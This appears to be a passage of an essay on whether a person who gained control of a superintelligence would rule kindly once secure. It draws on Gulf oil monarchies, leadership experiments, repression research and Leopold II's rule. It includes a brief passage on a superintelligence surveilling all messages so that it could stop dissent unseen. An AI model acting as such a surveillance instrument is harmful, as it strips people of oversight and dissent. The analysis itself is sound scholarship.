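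Another survey, the Arab Barometer, includes a question from Welzel's index of emancipative values on whether men make better leaders than women. *Has prosperity fuelled secular liberalism* reports that 65% of Kuwaitis said they do in 2021–22. In Saudi Arabia, 77% said so in 2011. Among Kuwaitis, 56% thought it impermissible for a woman to travel abroad alone, and 47% preferred men and women to be physically separated at work. Kuwaitis were even more likely than Egyptians, who are far poorer, to name religious figures as role models.

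Most people in the Gulf monarchies seem to feel about as comfortable as people in other rich countries. Crabtree, in *High Life Ratings Set GCC States Apart in Arab World*, reports that a median of 44% of nationals in five Gulf states rated their lives highly enough for Gallup to class them as "thriving", compared with 43% in 35 high-income countries. In Kuwait, 65% said their quality of life was better than their parents'. These results make it less likely that Inglehart's theory can be rescued by arguing that Gulf citizens have money but don't feel safe. However, thriving isn't quite the same as security, and Kuwaitis over 40 can remember the Iraqi invasion of 1990.

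A second defence is that values lag behind wealth by a generation. If so, young people, who have known only prosperity, should be the most liberal. *Has prosperity fuelled secular liberalism* describes two telephone surveys that found the reverse on some questions. Lisa Blaydes and colleagues asked 847 Qatari citizens whether women should be allowed to work outside the home if they wish. Among women, 82% strongly agreed, and young men were the group most opposed. In the survey of 1,050 Kuwaiti citizens, 49% of men thought violence against an adulterous woman was justified, and support for honour violence was highest among the young.

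The Middle East Policy Council's *GCC Youth Survey Report* likewise found that the youngest age group was often the most conservative, and that Qataris were the most conservative nationality. It also found that women were generally more conservative than men, so the young men in the other surveys may be defending a particular privilege rather than tradition in general. None of these surveys followed the same generation for decades, as Inglehart did in Europe, and the young may change. Still, if safe childhoods produce tolerant adults, young people in some of the richest countries in the world should be more tolerant than these surveys found.

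Outside the Gulf, too, places with similar incomes can differ in their values. Incomes in Hong Kong and Canada both rose from about $25,000 per head in 2000 to about $50,000 in 2020. *Worldwide divergence of values* reports that acceptance of homosexuality, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada but only from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong. Hong Kong moved in the direction Inglehart would predict, but its gap with Canada widened from 0.20 to 0.30.

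### Income without independence

*Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross 2001) quotes Inglehart's 1997 remark that if wealth led automatically to democracy, "then Kuwait and Libya would be model democracies". He thought that wealth promotes democracy through two changes that usually come with it. Education makes people better at organising and communicating, and specialised jobs in industry and services get them used to thinking for themselves and give them skills that employers and governments need. A country that sells oil can become rich without either change.

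Welzel's account, which ties the value of freedom to people's own resources, leads to the same conclusion. Much of the oil money reaches people through the government, and most Kuwaiti and Qatari citizens with jobs work for the state. A ministry clerk with a degree may have a large house and a generous pension, but the government that provides them could take them away. He also has less need for unusual skills than a Dane with the same income. In a ranking of 126 countries, Gulf oil producers scored far worse on innovation than their wealth would suggest, according to The Economist's *Arab states are losing the race for technological development*.

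The explanation works better for jobs than for education. *Oil, Islam, and Women* (Ross 2008) points out that girls' schooling in the Middle East was unusually poor before 1970 and has since caught up unusually fast. If a lack of schooling explained the gap in values, that gap should have narrowed more than it has.

On this explanation of the Gulf, security changes people's values only when it comes with an independent livelihood, so independence may cause much of the change that Inglehart credits to security. The subjects of a controller who made everybody rich would be in the ministry clerk's position, with plenty of money and no bargaining power. The controller would be completely independent, but he would not have earned his independence by developing skills that other people need, and he would not have to work with anyone as an equal.

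### How oil money keeps rulers in office

Political scientists call a country a *rentier state* if its government relies largely on *rents* from abroad, meaning income far above the cost of producing what it sells. A barrel of Saudi oil takes few workers to pump and costs little to produce compared with what it sells for. Most of the difference goes to the state, which can use it to avoid depending on its citizens.

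First, the government doesn't need to tax people much. Kings in early modern England and France had to bargain with their subjects to raise taxes, and many historians trace representative government to that bargaining. A ruler who sells oil can avoid this bargaining. After the discovery of oil, the rulers of Kuwait and Qatar became less accountable to the merchants who had helped finance them.

Second, the government can buy loyalty with jobs, subsidies and contracts. When protests spread across the Arab world in early 2011, the emir of Kuwait gave every citizen 1,000 dinars (about $3,500) and free basic food for more than a year. King Abdullah of Saudi Arabia announced well over $100 billion in spending on housing, salaries and benefits. Governments can also fund loyal associations that leave little room for independent ones.

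Third, the government can hire soldiers, police and informers to deal with anybody the money doesn't satisfy. Bahrain's monarchy crushed protests in 2011 with help from Saudi troops.

The second step is less reliable than it sounds. *What Money Can't Buy* reports that even in Qatar, people's satisfaction with their economic situation depends on how fairly they think the state distributes benefits, as well as on how much they receive. Someone with a free house may still resent a neighbour who got a better one through a cousin in the ministry. The political scientist Michael Herb, cited in a Fair Observer article, observes that monarchs in Iraq, Libya and Iran all fell while their oil revenue was rising.

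Ross tested the theory on 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He scored each government from 0 (complete autocracy) to 10 (full democracy), and predicted the score from oil exports five years earlier, allowing for income, religion, the country's previous score and other factors. Each percentage point of national income that came from oil exports lowered the predicted score by about 0.035 points. Kuwait's oil exports were worth 46% of its national income, which implies a predicted score about 1.5 points lower than it would be without them.

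He also found some support for each step. Countries that raised more of their revenue from ordinary taxes were more democratic, and allowing for this reduced the apparent effect of oil by 17%. Allowing for government spending reduced it by 7%, and for military spending by 6%. The three steps, at least as he could measure them, therefore leave most of the effect unexplained.

Geography is a bigger problem, because the effect of oil fell by about 60% when Ross allowed for whether a country was on the Arabian Peninsula. Kuwait's oil would then account for only about 0.6 of a point, while being on the peninsula went with a loss of 3.7 points. Oil and location overlap so heavily that statistics can't separate their effects well. But something about the region other than the quantity of oil seems to matter a great deal, perhaps its ruling families or their alliances with Britain and America.

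### Would the Gulf have been democratic without oil?

In 2011 the political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo argued that comparing countries with one another was a mistaken way to study the effect of oil, because countries such as Kuwait and Denmark differ in many ways that no researcher can measure. They instead compared countries with their own past, using records of governments from the nineteenth century onward and of resources from about 1900. They found that countries did not become more autocratic as they came to rely more on oil and, if anything, became slightly more democratic. The Gulf states were autocracies before anyone found oil there, and without it they might now be poor autocracies.

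Ross himself reported in a footnote that the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant once he allowed for every lasting difference between countries. Latin America also fits the theory badly. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* describes research by Thad Dunning which found that the region's oil-rich countries have been more democratic on average than their neighbours, and that its dictatorships with oil were more likely to democratise.

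Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that the century-long comparison obscured a change in oil's effect. Until the 1970s, foreign companies took much of the profit from oil in developing countries. Governments then nationalised their oil industries and kept the money, and from about 1980 oil did hold back democracy, even in Haber and Menaldo's own data. Their answer is plausible, but it relies on a few decades in which many other things happened, including the end of the Cold War.

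Scholars still disagree about whether oil prevents democracy in general, and many now think that it depends on the institutions a country already has. The narrower claim that oil makes authoritarian governments last longer has better support, and it is more useful for the question of secure rulers. Ross (2013), in *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, finds robust evidence for it. Oil has made some autocrats safer in office, and few of them have used that safety to give up power.

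Kuwait came closest to emancipation. According to Carnegie Endowment (2008), its competing economic and social elites might gradually bring better representation, even though the state did not depend on citizens for revenue. Gulf House (2021) gave Kuwait 525 out of 1,000 for political participation, the highest score in the Gulf, and Saudi Arabia 227. But parliament depended on the emir's consent, and in May 2024 he dissolved it and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years.

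### Oil and women's work

Ross argues that oil also holds back equality between men and women, through its effect on the job market. Oil exports push up the value of a country's currency, which makes imported shirts cheaper than shirts sewn at home, so clothing factories close or never open. In many developing countries, these factories give large numbers of women their first paid jobs. Oil money also creates work in construction and shops, but custom often reserves those jobs for men. Husbands earn more and the government hands out more, so families have less need of a second income. With fewer women in paid work, fewer meet, organise and press for their rights.

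In North Africa, Morocco and Tunisia have little oil, and both developed clothing industries that sell to Europe. By 1980 three quarters of Morocco's textile workers were women. Algeria was richer than Morocco and had socialist governments, but its economy depended on oil and gas and it exported almost no clothes. In 2002 women held 6% of the seats in Algeria's parliament, 11% in Morocco's and 23% in Tunisia's.

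Across countries, an additional $1,280 of oil income per head was associated with a drop of about two percentage points in women's share of seats, which averaged 12.5% at the time. Ross concluded that oil, not Islam, was to blame for women's position in the Middle East. *Oil, Islam, Women, and Geography* (Groh 2012) re-examined the data and found that they did not justify this conclusion. Ross's reply, *What's So Special about the Arabian Peninsula?* (Ross 2012), addressed the same regional puzzle that had complicated his work on democracy.

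Jordan supports the critics, at least on attitudes. It has hardly any oil, yet on an index of acceptance of homosexuality, abortion and divorce it scores 0.06 out of 1, among the lowest of 93 societies in *Emancipating Sexuality*. Jordan has received a lot of foreign aid, and money from Jordanians working in the Gulf, which Ross thinks has much the same effect as oil. But religion and family custom probably contribute to a score that low.

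### Norway had voters first

Norway, also a major oil exporter, scores above 0.6 on the same index. Its governments have answered to parliament since 1884, and women have had the vote since 1913. Drillers found the first large oil field in 1969. The politicians who decided how to use the money knew that voters could remove them. They put most of it into a national savings fund and kept taxes high.

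Oil did not push Norwegian women out of work either. Ross argues that this is because many already worked in services, which an oil boom helps. Norway also depended on oil less than the Gulf did. In the mid-1990s its fuel exports were worth 13% of national income, compared with 34% in Saudi Arabia and 46% in Kuwait. Norway was also already well off. In Ross's model, a $10 billion oil discovery in a country of 20 million lowers the democracy score by almost a full point if people earn $800 a year, but by only 0.16 of a point if they earn $8,000.

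So several things protected Norway, and we can't tell from one country which mattered most. But Norway does show that a government can stay accountable after gaining enormous public wealth if it was accountable before the money came. A controller, by contrast, would gain the wealth and become safe from removal at about the same time.

### Mohammed bin Salman

The surveys cover citizens, so evidence of how Gulf rulers behave has to come from the rulers' record. These rulers are a useful test of the socialization hypothesis because many of them grew up with every material comfort. Mohammed bin Salman was born in 1985 to a prince who governed Riyadh for decades and became king in 2015. He became crown prince in 2017 and has in practice run Saudi Arabia since about then.

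In private life, Saudis have become much freer under him. The religious police lost the power to arrest people in 2016. Cinemas reopened in 2018 after more than 30 years, and women got the right to drive a few months later. Since 2019, adult women have been able to get a passport and travel without a male guardian's permission. Many more women now have jobs. These are large improvements in the lives of millions of people, and a ruler who simply enjoyed domination would have had little reason to make them.

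Some of the new freedom depends on husbands. Two years after the driving ban ended, only 2% of Saudi women had a licence. *Has prosperity fuelled secular liberalism* recounts how Chaza Abou Daher and colleagues then offered free driving lessons to randomly chosen women. Of those offered lessons, 54% got a licence, compared with 10% of the others. Unmarried women travelled more and found jobs, but married women became less likely to go out unaccompanied, and some left work.

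The crown prince has not shown the same tolerance towards people who criticise him or make demands. In May 2018, weeks before the driving ban ended, the authorities arrested several women who had campaigned against it. One of them, Loujain al-Hathloul, spent almost three years in prison and said interrogators tortured her there. That October, Saudi agents killed the journalist Jamal Khashoggi inside the kingdom's consulate in Istanbul. An American intelligence assessment released in 2021 concluded that the crown prince had approved an operation to capture or kill Khashoggi. The crown prince denies ordering the killing. In 2022 a court sentenced Salma al-Shehab, a doctoral student at Leeds, to 34 years in prison over her posts on Twitter. Later rulings cut the sentence, and she left prison in 2025.

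Executions in Saudi Arabia have also increased. Amnesty International counted 65 in 2021 and 345 in 2024. By late December 2025, the campaign group Reprieve had counted at least 347 that year, about two thirds of them for non-lethal drug offences. In 2022 the crown prince told The Atlantic that the kingdom had largely limited the death penalty to murder and to crimes that endanger many lives.

The campaigners for women's right to drive are probably the most informative case. The government punished them even though it was about to let women drive, most likely because it did not want Saudis to think that campaigning works. Like the technology founders who favoured private freedom and disliked unions, the crown prince seems willing to give people more choice in their own lives but not a say in his decisions. Making everybody richer wouldn't remove his reason for denying them that say.

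### Brunei's penal code

The Sultan of Brunei, a small oil state on the island of Borneo, may be the ruler with the least to fear. Hassanal Bolkiah has reigned since 1967, is also prime minister, and has a personal fortune usually estimated in the tens of billions of dollars. The country has held no national elections for more than half a century. Citizens pay no income tax and get free schooling and health care. According to Ross's figures for the mid-1990s, Brunei relied on fuel exports more than any other country.

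In April 2019 the sultan of Brunei brought in the final part of a new Islamic penal code. It allowed death by stoning for adultery and for sex between men, and amputation for theft. He had no obvious material reason to do this, since nobody was threatening his rule and gay Bruneians had nothing that he needed. He may have believed that his religion required it, or wanted the standing of a pious ruler, and he could have had either motive however wealthy he was.

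Celebrities called for a boycott of the luxury hotels that Brunei owns abroad, and several foreign governments and companies objected. In May the sultan announced that Brunei's moratorium on executions would also cover the new code. Brunei had not executed anyone since 1957, so he may never have intended to carry out the sentences. But the penalties remain in law, and a gay man in Brunei has to rely on the sultan not changing his mind. The boycott could hurt the sultan's businesses and reputation a little, but it could not hurt a controller who didn't need foreign customers or care what foreigners thought.

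### Qatar's migrant workers

About nine in ten people in Qatar are foreigners, many of them labourers from South Asia and Africa. Under the *kafala* (sponsorship) system, a worker's right to stay in the country depended on one employer, whose permission he needed to change jobs or go home. Employers could therefore withhold wages, house workers in crowded camps and make them work in dangerous heat with little fear that they would leave.

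In 2010 Qatar won the right to host the 2022 football World Cup, and journalists, unions and human rights groups began to investigate the building sites. Delegates to the International Labour Organization filed a formal complaint in 2014. Qatar agreed to a reform programme in 2017, and the complaint was dropped. From 2018 most workers could leave the country without an exit permit, and from 2020 they could change jobs without their employer's consent. A minimum wage of 1,000 riyals (about $275) a month, plus food and housing, took effect in 2021. Human rights groups say that enforcement has been patchy and that many workers still pay illegal recruitment fees.

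These workers could not vote and the government could deport them, so they posed almost no danger to the emir, and fear doesn't explain why the state treated them badly for so long. Demand for cheap labour and a lack of interest in their welfare explain it better. A worker on the minimum wage earns $3,300 a year. Suppose a Qatari citizen lives on $99,000, and that the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to income. A dollar is then worth 30 times as much to the worker. If the government could move a dollar from the citizen to the worker without waste and chose not to, it would be counting the worker's welfare as less than a thirtieth of the citizen's.

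The sum is rough, and it doesn't account for the fact that most of the workers chose to come because wages at home were lower still, or that a much higher minimum wage would have meant fewer jobs for people who wanted them. It also doesn't apply directly to a ruler with robots, who would have no reason to exploit builders or to hire them. Whether he gave anything to people whose labour he didn't need would depend on how much he cared about them, and Qatar's record before 2010 suggests that great wealth does not make rulers care much about outsiders.

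### Rulers who are rich but not safe

Defenders of the claim about controllers can fairly object that Gulf rulers are not secure, because they face threats from both relatives and neighbours. A nephew murdered King Faisal of Saudi Arabia in 1975, and in Qatar the present emir's father overthrew his own father in 1995. Mohammed bin Salman pushed aside an older cousin to become Saudi crown prince, and in 2017 he detained dozens of princes, ministers and businessmen in a Riyadh hotel. Iraq occupied Kuwait in 1990, Saudi Arabia and its allies blockaded Qatar from 2017 to 2021, and a drone and missile attack in 2019 briefly halted about half of Saudi oil production.

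These rulers also treat their citizens well in material terms. A Kuwaiti or Qatari citizen gets housing help, health care, education and usually a job, whereas many poorer autocrats have robbed their people. This supports the idea that abundance makes rulers generous.

The objection is fairly strong for Saudi Arabia. A prince with many enemies may see a hostile columnist as part of a plot, and might have ignored Khashoggi if he had felt safer. The objection is weaker for the executions of drug smugglers, and very weak for Qatar's labourers or Brunei's penal code, because the people at risk posed no threat to the rulers.

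The threats also seem to have made these rulers kinder in some ways. Gulf monarchs gave the largest handouts of 2011 when they feared their own citizens. Saudi Arabia's opening up is part of Vision 2030, a plan for when oil no longer pays for everything. Watson and colleagues put the country's non-oil revenue at only about 10% of the total when the plan began. Without oil, the economy would need women to work, and the country would have to attract tourists and foreign investors. If Saudi oil were certain to last forever, the crown prince would have one less reason to fear unrest, but he would also have had less reason to let women drive.

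## Secure and insecure power: experiments and records of repression

Relatives, neighbouring states or crowds could still overthrow the Gulf rulers, so their record cannot show how they would have behaved without that threat. Psychologists have tried a similar comparison on a small scale by putting people in charge of a group and telling some of them that they might lose the position. People who enjoy authority undermined talented subordinates only when their own position was at risk. Of the existing research, this most strongly supports the idea that a secure ruler would be kinder.

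### Leaders who might lose their position

*The essential tension between leadership and power* (Maner and Mead, 2010) reports five experiments on when leaders serve their group and when they serve themselves. *Dominance and Prestige* (Maner and Case, 2016) describes the designs of these experiments and several later studies.

Participants filled in a questionnaire about what they wanted from high rank. Some items measured *dominance motivation*, the wish to have authority over people and give them orders. Others measured *prestige motivation*, the wish for respect and admiration. The researchers also put each participant in one of three situations:

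- Unstable leaders directed the group's work, judged its members and decided what they would be paid, but heard that roles might change depending on how everybody performed.
- Stable leaders had the same powers and could not lose them.
- Members of equal groups shared authority and split the payment evenly.

In one experiment, the group had to build a puzzle, and the experimenter mentioned that one member was especially good at it. The leader could make this person the director, the builder or the timer, a minor role. Leaders with high dominance motivation tended to make the expert the timer if their own position was unstable. In a second experiment, such leaders sent the expert away and kept somebody inept, and in a third they kept the best clues to themselves. Each of these choices made the group less likely to succeed. Leaders in stable positions did none of these things, even if they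 had high dominance motivation, and neither did members of groups in which everyone had equal power.

Later experiments found the same pattern with other tactics. In *On keeping your enemies close*, Mead and Maner found that dominance-seeking leaders tried to stay near a group member who threatened their power, but only when they could lose that power. According to Maner and Case, such leaders chose to share a room with a skilled subordinate even after hearing that working in separate rooms would produce better results. They also limited the messages this person could exchange with colleagues, and gave a gifted student of English a difficult maths task.

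Maner and Case conclude that unstable power may corrupt more than absolute power. If they are right, some cruelty that people blame on absolute power may come from fear of losing it.

### Why the secure leaders behaved better

An unstable leader who makes the expert the director risks losing control of the group, while a stable leader risks nothing. A leader whose concern for the group never changed would therefore hold the expert back when unstable and promote the expert when stable. This fits the earlier explanation that secure leaders are more generous because they give up less by it, and the experiments give no reason to think that the stable leaders' values had changed.

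The results from the equal groups support the same conclusion. Secure leaders stopped doing harm, as did people without any special power, but there is no sign that security made them more generous than that. Stable leaders in the experiments also never had to give up anything for the group. They could do well by the others just because they wanted the task to go well, so even a very small *w* would have been enough.

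A controller would keep some of the motives that security removed in the laboratory. He could not lose power to a talented subordinate, but he could still resent being corrected by one. *Cheating at the Top*, a study of dominance and dishonesty, argues that dominant people seek personal advantages even when they have no competitors. On that view, they may want power mainly to escape constraints and take a larger share, and total security would remove whatever constraints remained.

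In another part of the experiments, the researchers told some groups that they were competing with a rival group. Dominance-seeking leaders then stopped sidelining the expert, even though their own position was unstable, and began to see talented colleagues as allies. These leaders behaved worse when their position was threatened but better when their group faced a rival, and a controller would face neither threat. Governments have sometimes extended rights to people whose help they needed in a war, and a ruler without foreign enemies would not need that help.

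Leaders with high prestige motivation helped the group whether or not their position was safe. Who becomes the controller may therefore matter more than how safe that person feels. A person who wants sincere admiration has a lasting reason to treat people well, because nobody can force others to feel it. But the race to control a superintelligence could easily favour people who like giving orders. The desire for admiration and the desire to give orders also tend to occur together, with correlations of about 0.30 to 0.65 in these studies, so few contenders would have only the desire for admiration.

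### Bosses who feel inadequate

A leader can feel threatened without being in danger of losing the job. In *When the Boss Feels Inadequate* (2009), Nathanael Fast and Serena Chen report four studies of people who have power but doubt their ability to use it. Two studies measured participants' power at work. In the other two, the researchers asked participants to recall a time when they had power or gave them a role in the laboratory, using one method in each study. One measure of aggression was the volume of the noise blast that participants chose for a stranger who gave wrong answers.

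Power was associated with more aggression only among people who felt incompetent. In two of the studies, the researchers boosted some participants' sense of their own worth, and the extra aggression disappeared. This supports the idea that powerful people lash out because they feel inadequate, and that reassurance can calm them.

This kind of reassurance differs from a secure hold on office. A controller who cannot be removed might still feel inadequate, particularly if every sensible decision came from a machine that understood the problem better. His subjects could try to keep him calm with praise, but then he would hear little about his mistakes.

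*Something to lose and nothing to gain* (Jordan, Sivanathan and Galinsky, 2011) reports four studies of risk-taking rather than aggression, comparing people with and without power in positions that were stable or likely to change. Powerful people took more risks when their position was unstable, and powerless people took more when theirs was stable. Jordan (2012), in *Power and Risk*, adds that the unstable powerful and the stable powerless also had faster heart rates, and that stress alone made people take more risks. She compares them to male primates, among whom a top-ranking male starts fewer fights than the males below him when the hierarchy is settled, but starts more when it is in flux.

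If this finding applies to rulers, a threatened ruler would be more likely to gamble on a war or a reckless reform, and security would spare the ruler's subjects some of those gambles. An earlier pair of experiments, which Maner and Case describe, found almost the reverse for some leaders. Those with high dominance or prestige motivation became especially cautious when they could lose their rank. When their rank was safe, all leaders took fairly large risks. Perhaps the results differ because of the tasks or the participants. Until someone explains the difference, it is unclear from this research whether a secure ruler would be more careful with other people's lives.

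### A stopwatch and a secret police

In these experiments, the worst a leader could do to the expert was assign a dull job or send them home, and the person sent home still got credit for taking part. Participants played for small payments or course credit, and the stake in one of the risk experiments was $5. A laboratory "leader" had held power for less than an hour and was about to give it back, while a dictator may expect to be shot if he loses it. Because the dictator's fear is so much greater, removing it might improve his conduct far more than these studies suggest. However, he may also have friends to protect, crimes to hide and a habit of violence, all of which would remain after the danger ended.

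The laboratory also removes only one kind of dependence. Stable leaders had nothing to fear from their subordinates, but they were still loosely accountable to an experimenter who had set the task, was recording the results and could stop the session. Most people in that position would want to look reasonable.

The findings may also reflect *demand effects*, in which participants guess what the researchers expect and act accordingly. Sturm and Antonakis criticize many experiments on power for this problem in their review *Interpersonal Power* (2015). Participants who hear that their role may be reassigned, and then that a colleague is brilliant, could probably guess what the researchers expect. But this would not explain why only people with high dominance motivation acted on the guess, unless they were more willing to do what was expected.

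Sample size is also a worry because the main result is an *interaction*, meaning that the effect of one thing depends on another. Suppose dominance motivation has an effect among unstable leaders and none among stable ones. Showing that the two effects differ takes about four times as many participants as showing the effect among unstable leaders alone. The researcher needs twice as many groups, and each must be twice as large because the difference between two estimates contains the errors of both. Small studies of interactions often produce results that other teams cannot repeat. The follow-up studies all found the same pattern, which is reassuring, but they came from the same laboratory, so they are not independent replications.

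Research on power rarely studies people who actually hold it. *Rival or comrade?* (Feenstra, Oedzes and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 339 studies of how power affects the way people treat others. In 82% of them, the researchers created the power, for example by assigning roles or asking people to remember having it. Only 16.5% measured power that people already had.

### Governments that face a threat

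Research on governments involves real rulers and much higher stakes, but researchers can't randomly assign rulers to safe or unsafe positions. Political scientists use *repression* to mean what a government does to stop people challenging it, from banning newspapers to torture and killing. They usually score each country's repression once a year, often from the annual reports of Amnesty International and the US State Department, so each observation is a *country-year*.

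The most consistent finding is that governments repress more when people challenge them. Christian Davenport, who reviewed decades of research in 2007, called this the *law of coercive responsiveness*. His 1995 study covered 53 countries from 1948 to 1982, or up to 1,855 country-years. Many kinds of government, including democracies, respond this way, though democracies are generally less violent.

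If threats cause repression, a ruler who never faced a threat should have much less reason to repress. This is good evidence for the claim about controllers, and it concerns the conduct that matters most to subjects.

But the law describes responses to challenges, and a challenge doesn't have to be dangerous. A student who mocks the ruler online poses a challenge of a sort, even to a secure ruler. Most of the research counts protests, strikes, riots and rebellions, which can embarrass a government or change its policy even when they have no chance of removing it. A controller who had made rebellion impossible could still want the mockery to stop.

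Security can also result from repression. Abel Escribà-Folch found in *Repression, Political Threats, and Survival under Autocracy* (2013) that repression helps autocrats stay in office. A dictator who has jailed every organiser may spend the next decade in relative calm. A researcher who looked only at that decade would see a secure ruler using little violence and might conclude that security was the reason. A controller might become secure in the same way, by first disarming or imprisoning everyone who could object.

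### When nobody dares to resist

The yearly scores record what governments did to people but not what people avoided by keeping quiet. If everyone knows that a protest will end in a massacre, nobody protests, and the year's record shows no massacre. North Korea has almost no street protests, but in 2014 a United Nations inquiry estimated that the country held between 80,000 and 120,000 people in political prison camps.

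Emily Hencken Ritter therefore argued in 2014 that researchers should study the onset of repression and its severity separately. A leader's security can affect both how often disputes turn into open conflict and how harshly the leader responds when they do, and these effects may go in different directions.

Which ruler looks harsher can depend on how repression is measured. In an invented example, an insecure ruler faces five protests in separate years over a decade and jails 200 people each time, while a secure ruler faces one protest and jails 1,000. Their totals are equal. The secure ruler looks milder if researchers count the years with any repression (one against five), but five times as severe if they count the people jailed per protest.

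| Ruler | Protests in ten years | People jailed after each | Total jailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure | 5 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Secure | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Which figure matters depends on why the secure ruler faced only one protest. He may deserve some credit if his subjects were content, but if they were terrified, the four missing protests are a further harm of his rule. Ordinary data on repression rarely show which is true, because frightened people also give pollsters cautious answers.

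Records of repression would make it nearly impossible to judge a superintelligence that controlled a country. If it read every message, it could stop a movement that had only three members, and the country might go for decades without a political prisoner. The annual reports would have nothing to record, whether or not anybody wanted a different ruler.

### Dictators who escape their allies

Most dictators have more to fear from their colleagues than from popular uprisings. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), Milan Svolik counted 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Coups removed 205 of them, about two thirds, while popular uprisings removed 32. *Personalization of power and mass uprisings in dictatorships* reports that mass uprisings occurred in fewer than 4% of years under autocratic rule, and that nearly 60% of autocratic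 regimes never faced a major non-violent campaign.

Svolik separates *contested* autocrats, whose allies can credibly threaten to remove them, from *established* ones, who have gathered so much power that their allies no longer can. A dictator moves from contested to established in small steps. He replaces a general with a cousin, then takes over the appointment of ministers, and at each step his allies must decide whether to risk a coup. If they wait too long, a coup becomes hopeless. Few dictators get that far, but those who do tend to stay in office until they die or something outside the ruling circle brings them down.

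Among rulers who have existed, an established autocrat comes closest to a controller. Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Personalization of power and repression in dictatorships*, found that repression rises as a dictator takes power away from his allies. If freedom from rivals made rulers kind, we would expect repression to fall as this happens.

This research used data on *personalism*, the degree to which one individual holds power that a party or an army could otherwise share. The index comes from questions about each dictator in each year, such as whether he personally controls the security services, picks the party's leaders and promotes officers out of loyalty. Because it measures degrees, researchers can follow one dictatorship as its leader gathers power, as well as compare different countries. One of the questions is whether the dictator purges officers. A purge is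 itself a kind of repression, so a small part of the link between personalism and repression may be built into the measure.

Davenport similarly found that single-party regimes, where a leader usually has to deal with a committee of colleagues, have been less repressive than other dictatorships. Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu (2025), in *The Personalist Penalty*, found a comparable gap in economic growth. Personalist regimes grow more slowly than democracies, while dictatorships with stronger institutions grow about as fast. They attribute the gap to some combination of low private investment, poor public services and conflict. A superintelligence could make up for the missing investment, but public services depend partly on whether the ruler wants to provide them.

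A defender of the claim can answer that personalist dictators are not really safe. Chin, Escribà-Folch and colleagues (2022), in *Reshaping the Threat Environment*, found that the danger changes form as a dictator gathers power. At low levels of personalism he risks a coup by insiders who want to keep the regime and replace him. At middling levels he risks a coup that would end the regime, and at high levels he risks assassination. A leader who can be removed only by killing him has more to fear from losing power than one whom a committee can vote out and who may then retire. He may therefore repress more, even if he has become less likely to lose power.

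This answer is plausible, and the existing data cannot rule it out. If it is right, the personalism studies measure a loss of accountability mixed with an uncertain change in security. That makes them weaker evidence against the claim than they first appear, but it does not make them evidence for it. The answer also implies that even the dictators who dominated their colleagues most completely were not secure enough to test the claim.

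Some of the harm that dominant dictators did was not a response to danger. In 1959 Peng Dehuai, China's defence minister, criticised the Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's programme of forced collective farming and rapid industrialisation. Mao purged him and continued the programme, which caused a famine that killed tens of millions of people. Mao may have seen Peng as a rival, so fear probably played some part in the purge. But the programme itself was a mistake that colleagues with the power to overrule Mao could have ended sooner. A superintelligence might give a controller much better advice than Mao got, but the controller would have to ask for it and listen.

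### Security without accountability

Security and accountability are separate, so rulers can combine them in four ways:

| | Accountable | Not accountable |
|---|---|---|
| **Secure** | A prime minister with a large majority; loosely, a stable leader in an experiment | A controller; the nearest real case is an established autocrat |
| **Insecure** | A prime minister about to lose an election; loosely, an unstable leader in an experiment | A dictator who expects a coup |

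The experiments compare the two cells on the left and suggest that a leader who is still supervised behaves better when safe. The research on threats compares governments within each column, but the safest unaccountable rulers it covers still had enemies, and some had become safe by crushing opponents.

Other research examines whether elections restrain rulers. Davenport's 2007 book on democracy and repression covered 137 countries from 1976 to 1996 and found that competitive elections generally make governments less violent, though this protection weakens during conflict. A study of Brazilian mayors by Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan (2011) isolates the effect of elections more cleanly because the law barred mayors from a third consecutive term. Using audits of towns picked by lottery, they found that mayors who could run again stole about 27% less than mayors who could not. Voters could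 no longer punish the term-limited mayors, but those mayors were also about to leave office and may have been saving for it, which a ruler who faces no threat would not need to do.

No study has observed the top right cell, a secure ruler who is accountable to nobody, in its pure form, and its value can't be calculated from the other three cells. Suppose that harm to subjects scores 30 under an insecure accountable ruler, 20 under a secure accountable one and 70 under an insecure dictator. A controller would score 60 if security always removes 10 points, but could score 25 if fear causes most of what dictators do, or 80 if secure leaders behave well only because somebody is watching.

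Whether subjects gain or lose when a ruler reaches the top right cell also depends on where he started. A dictator who gained control of a superintelligence would move straight up the right-hand column, losing his fear but remaining unaccountable, so his subjects might well be better off. An elected president or the head of a company would start on the left and move diagonally, becoming both secure and unaccountable. With the invented figures, the arithmetic answer is that the dictator's subjects gain 10 points and the president's subjects lose 30.

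## Two kings: Leopold II and Jigme Singye Wangchuck

From 1885 to 1908, Leopold II reigned in Belgium under a constitution and personally owned the Congo Free State, a central African territory more than 70 times the size of Belgium. He was accountable for how he ruled in Belgium but not in the Congo. Comparisons between elected leaders and dictators usually involve people with different characters, but Leopold had the same character, childhood and private fortune in both places. Belgians did fairly well under him, while his agents in the Congo took hostages and killed people to force the population to collect rubber.

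Jigme Singye Wangchuck, king of Bhutan from 1972 to 2006, is a more hopeful example because he voluntarily gave up most of his power. But around 1990, about 100,000 Nepali-speaking people left the country, many of them forced out by soldiers or officials.

### Leopold in Belgium

The political scientist Bueno de Mesquita (2007), in *Leopold II and the Selectorate*, treats Leopold's rule of both Belgium and the Congo as a nearly perfect natural experiment. In Belgium the king had real power and twice got rid of cabinets whose policies he disliked, but he could not govern without ministers and a parliament, which he openly regretted. Early in his reign, only 137,000 of nearly six million Belgians (about 2%) could vote, though Belgium was still more democratic than the European average.

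Leopold backed a large programme of road and railway building in 1886 to relieve unemployment. In 1889 he supported a law that banned the employment of children under 12 and limited older children to 12 hours of work a day. Bueno de Mesquita also credits him with helping to introduce votes for all men and compulsory primary schooling.

This gives Leopold too much credit. Parliament granted all men the vote in 1893 during a general strike, and Belgium made schooling compulsory only in 1914, after his death. Bueno de Mesquita also says that Leopold strengthened Belgium's growth, but the regression he published implies that energy use, his measure of economic activity, grew more slowly during the reign than in the other years between 1830 and 1991.

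Belgians got these reforms whoever deserves the credit, so the contrast with the Congo holds. Workers got the law of 1889 before most of them could vote, three years after strikes and riots spread through the industrial towns. They could stop the mines, so the government had to take some notice of them.

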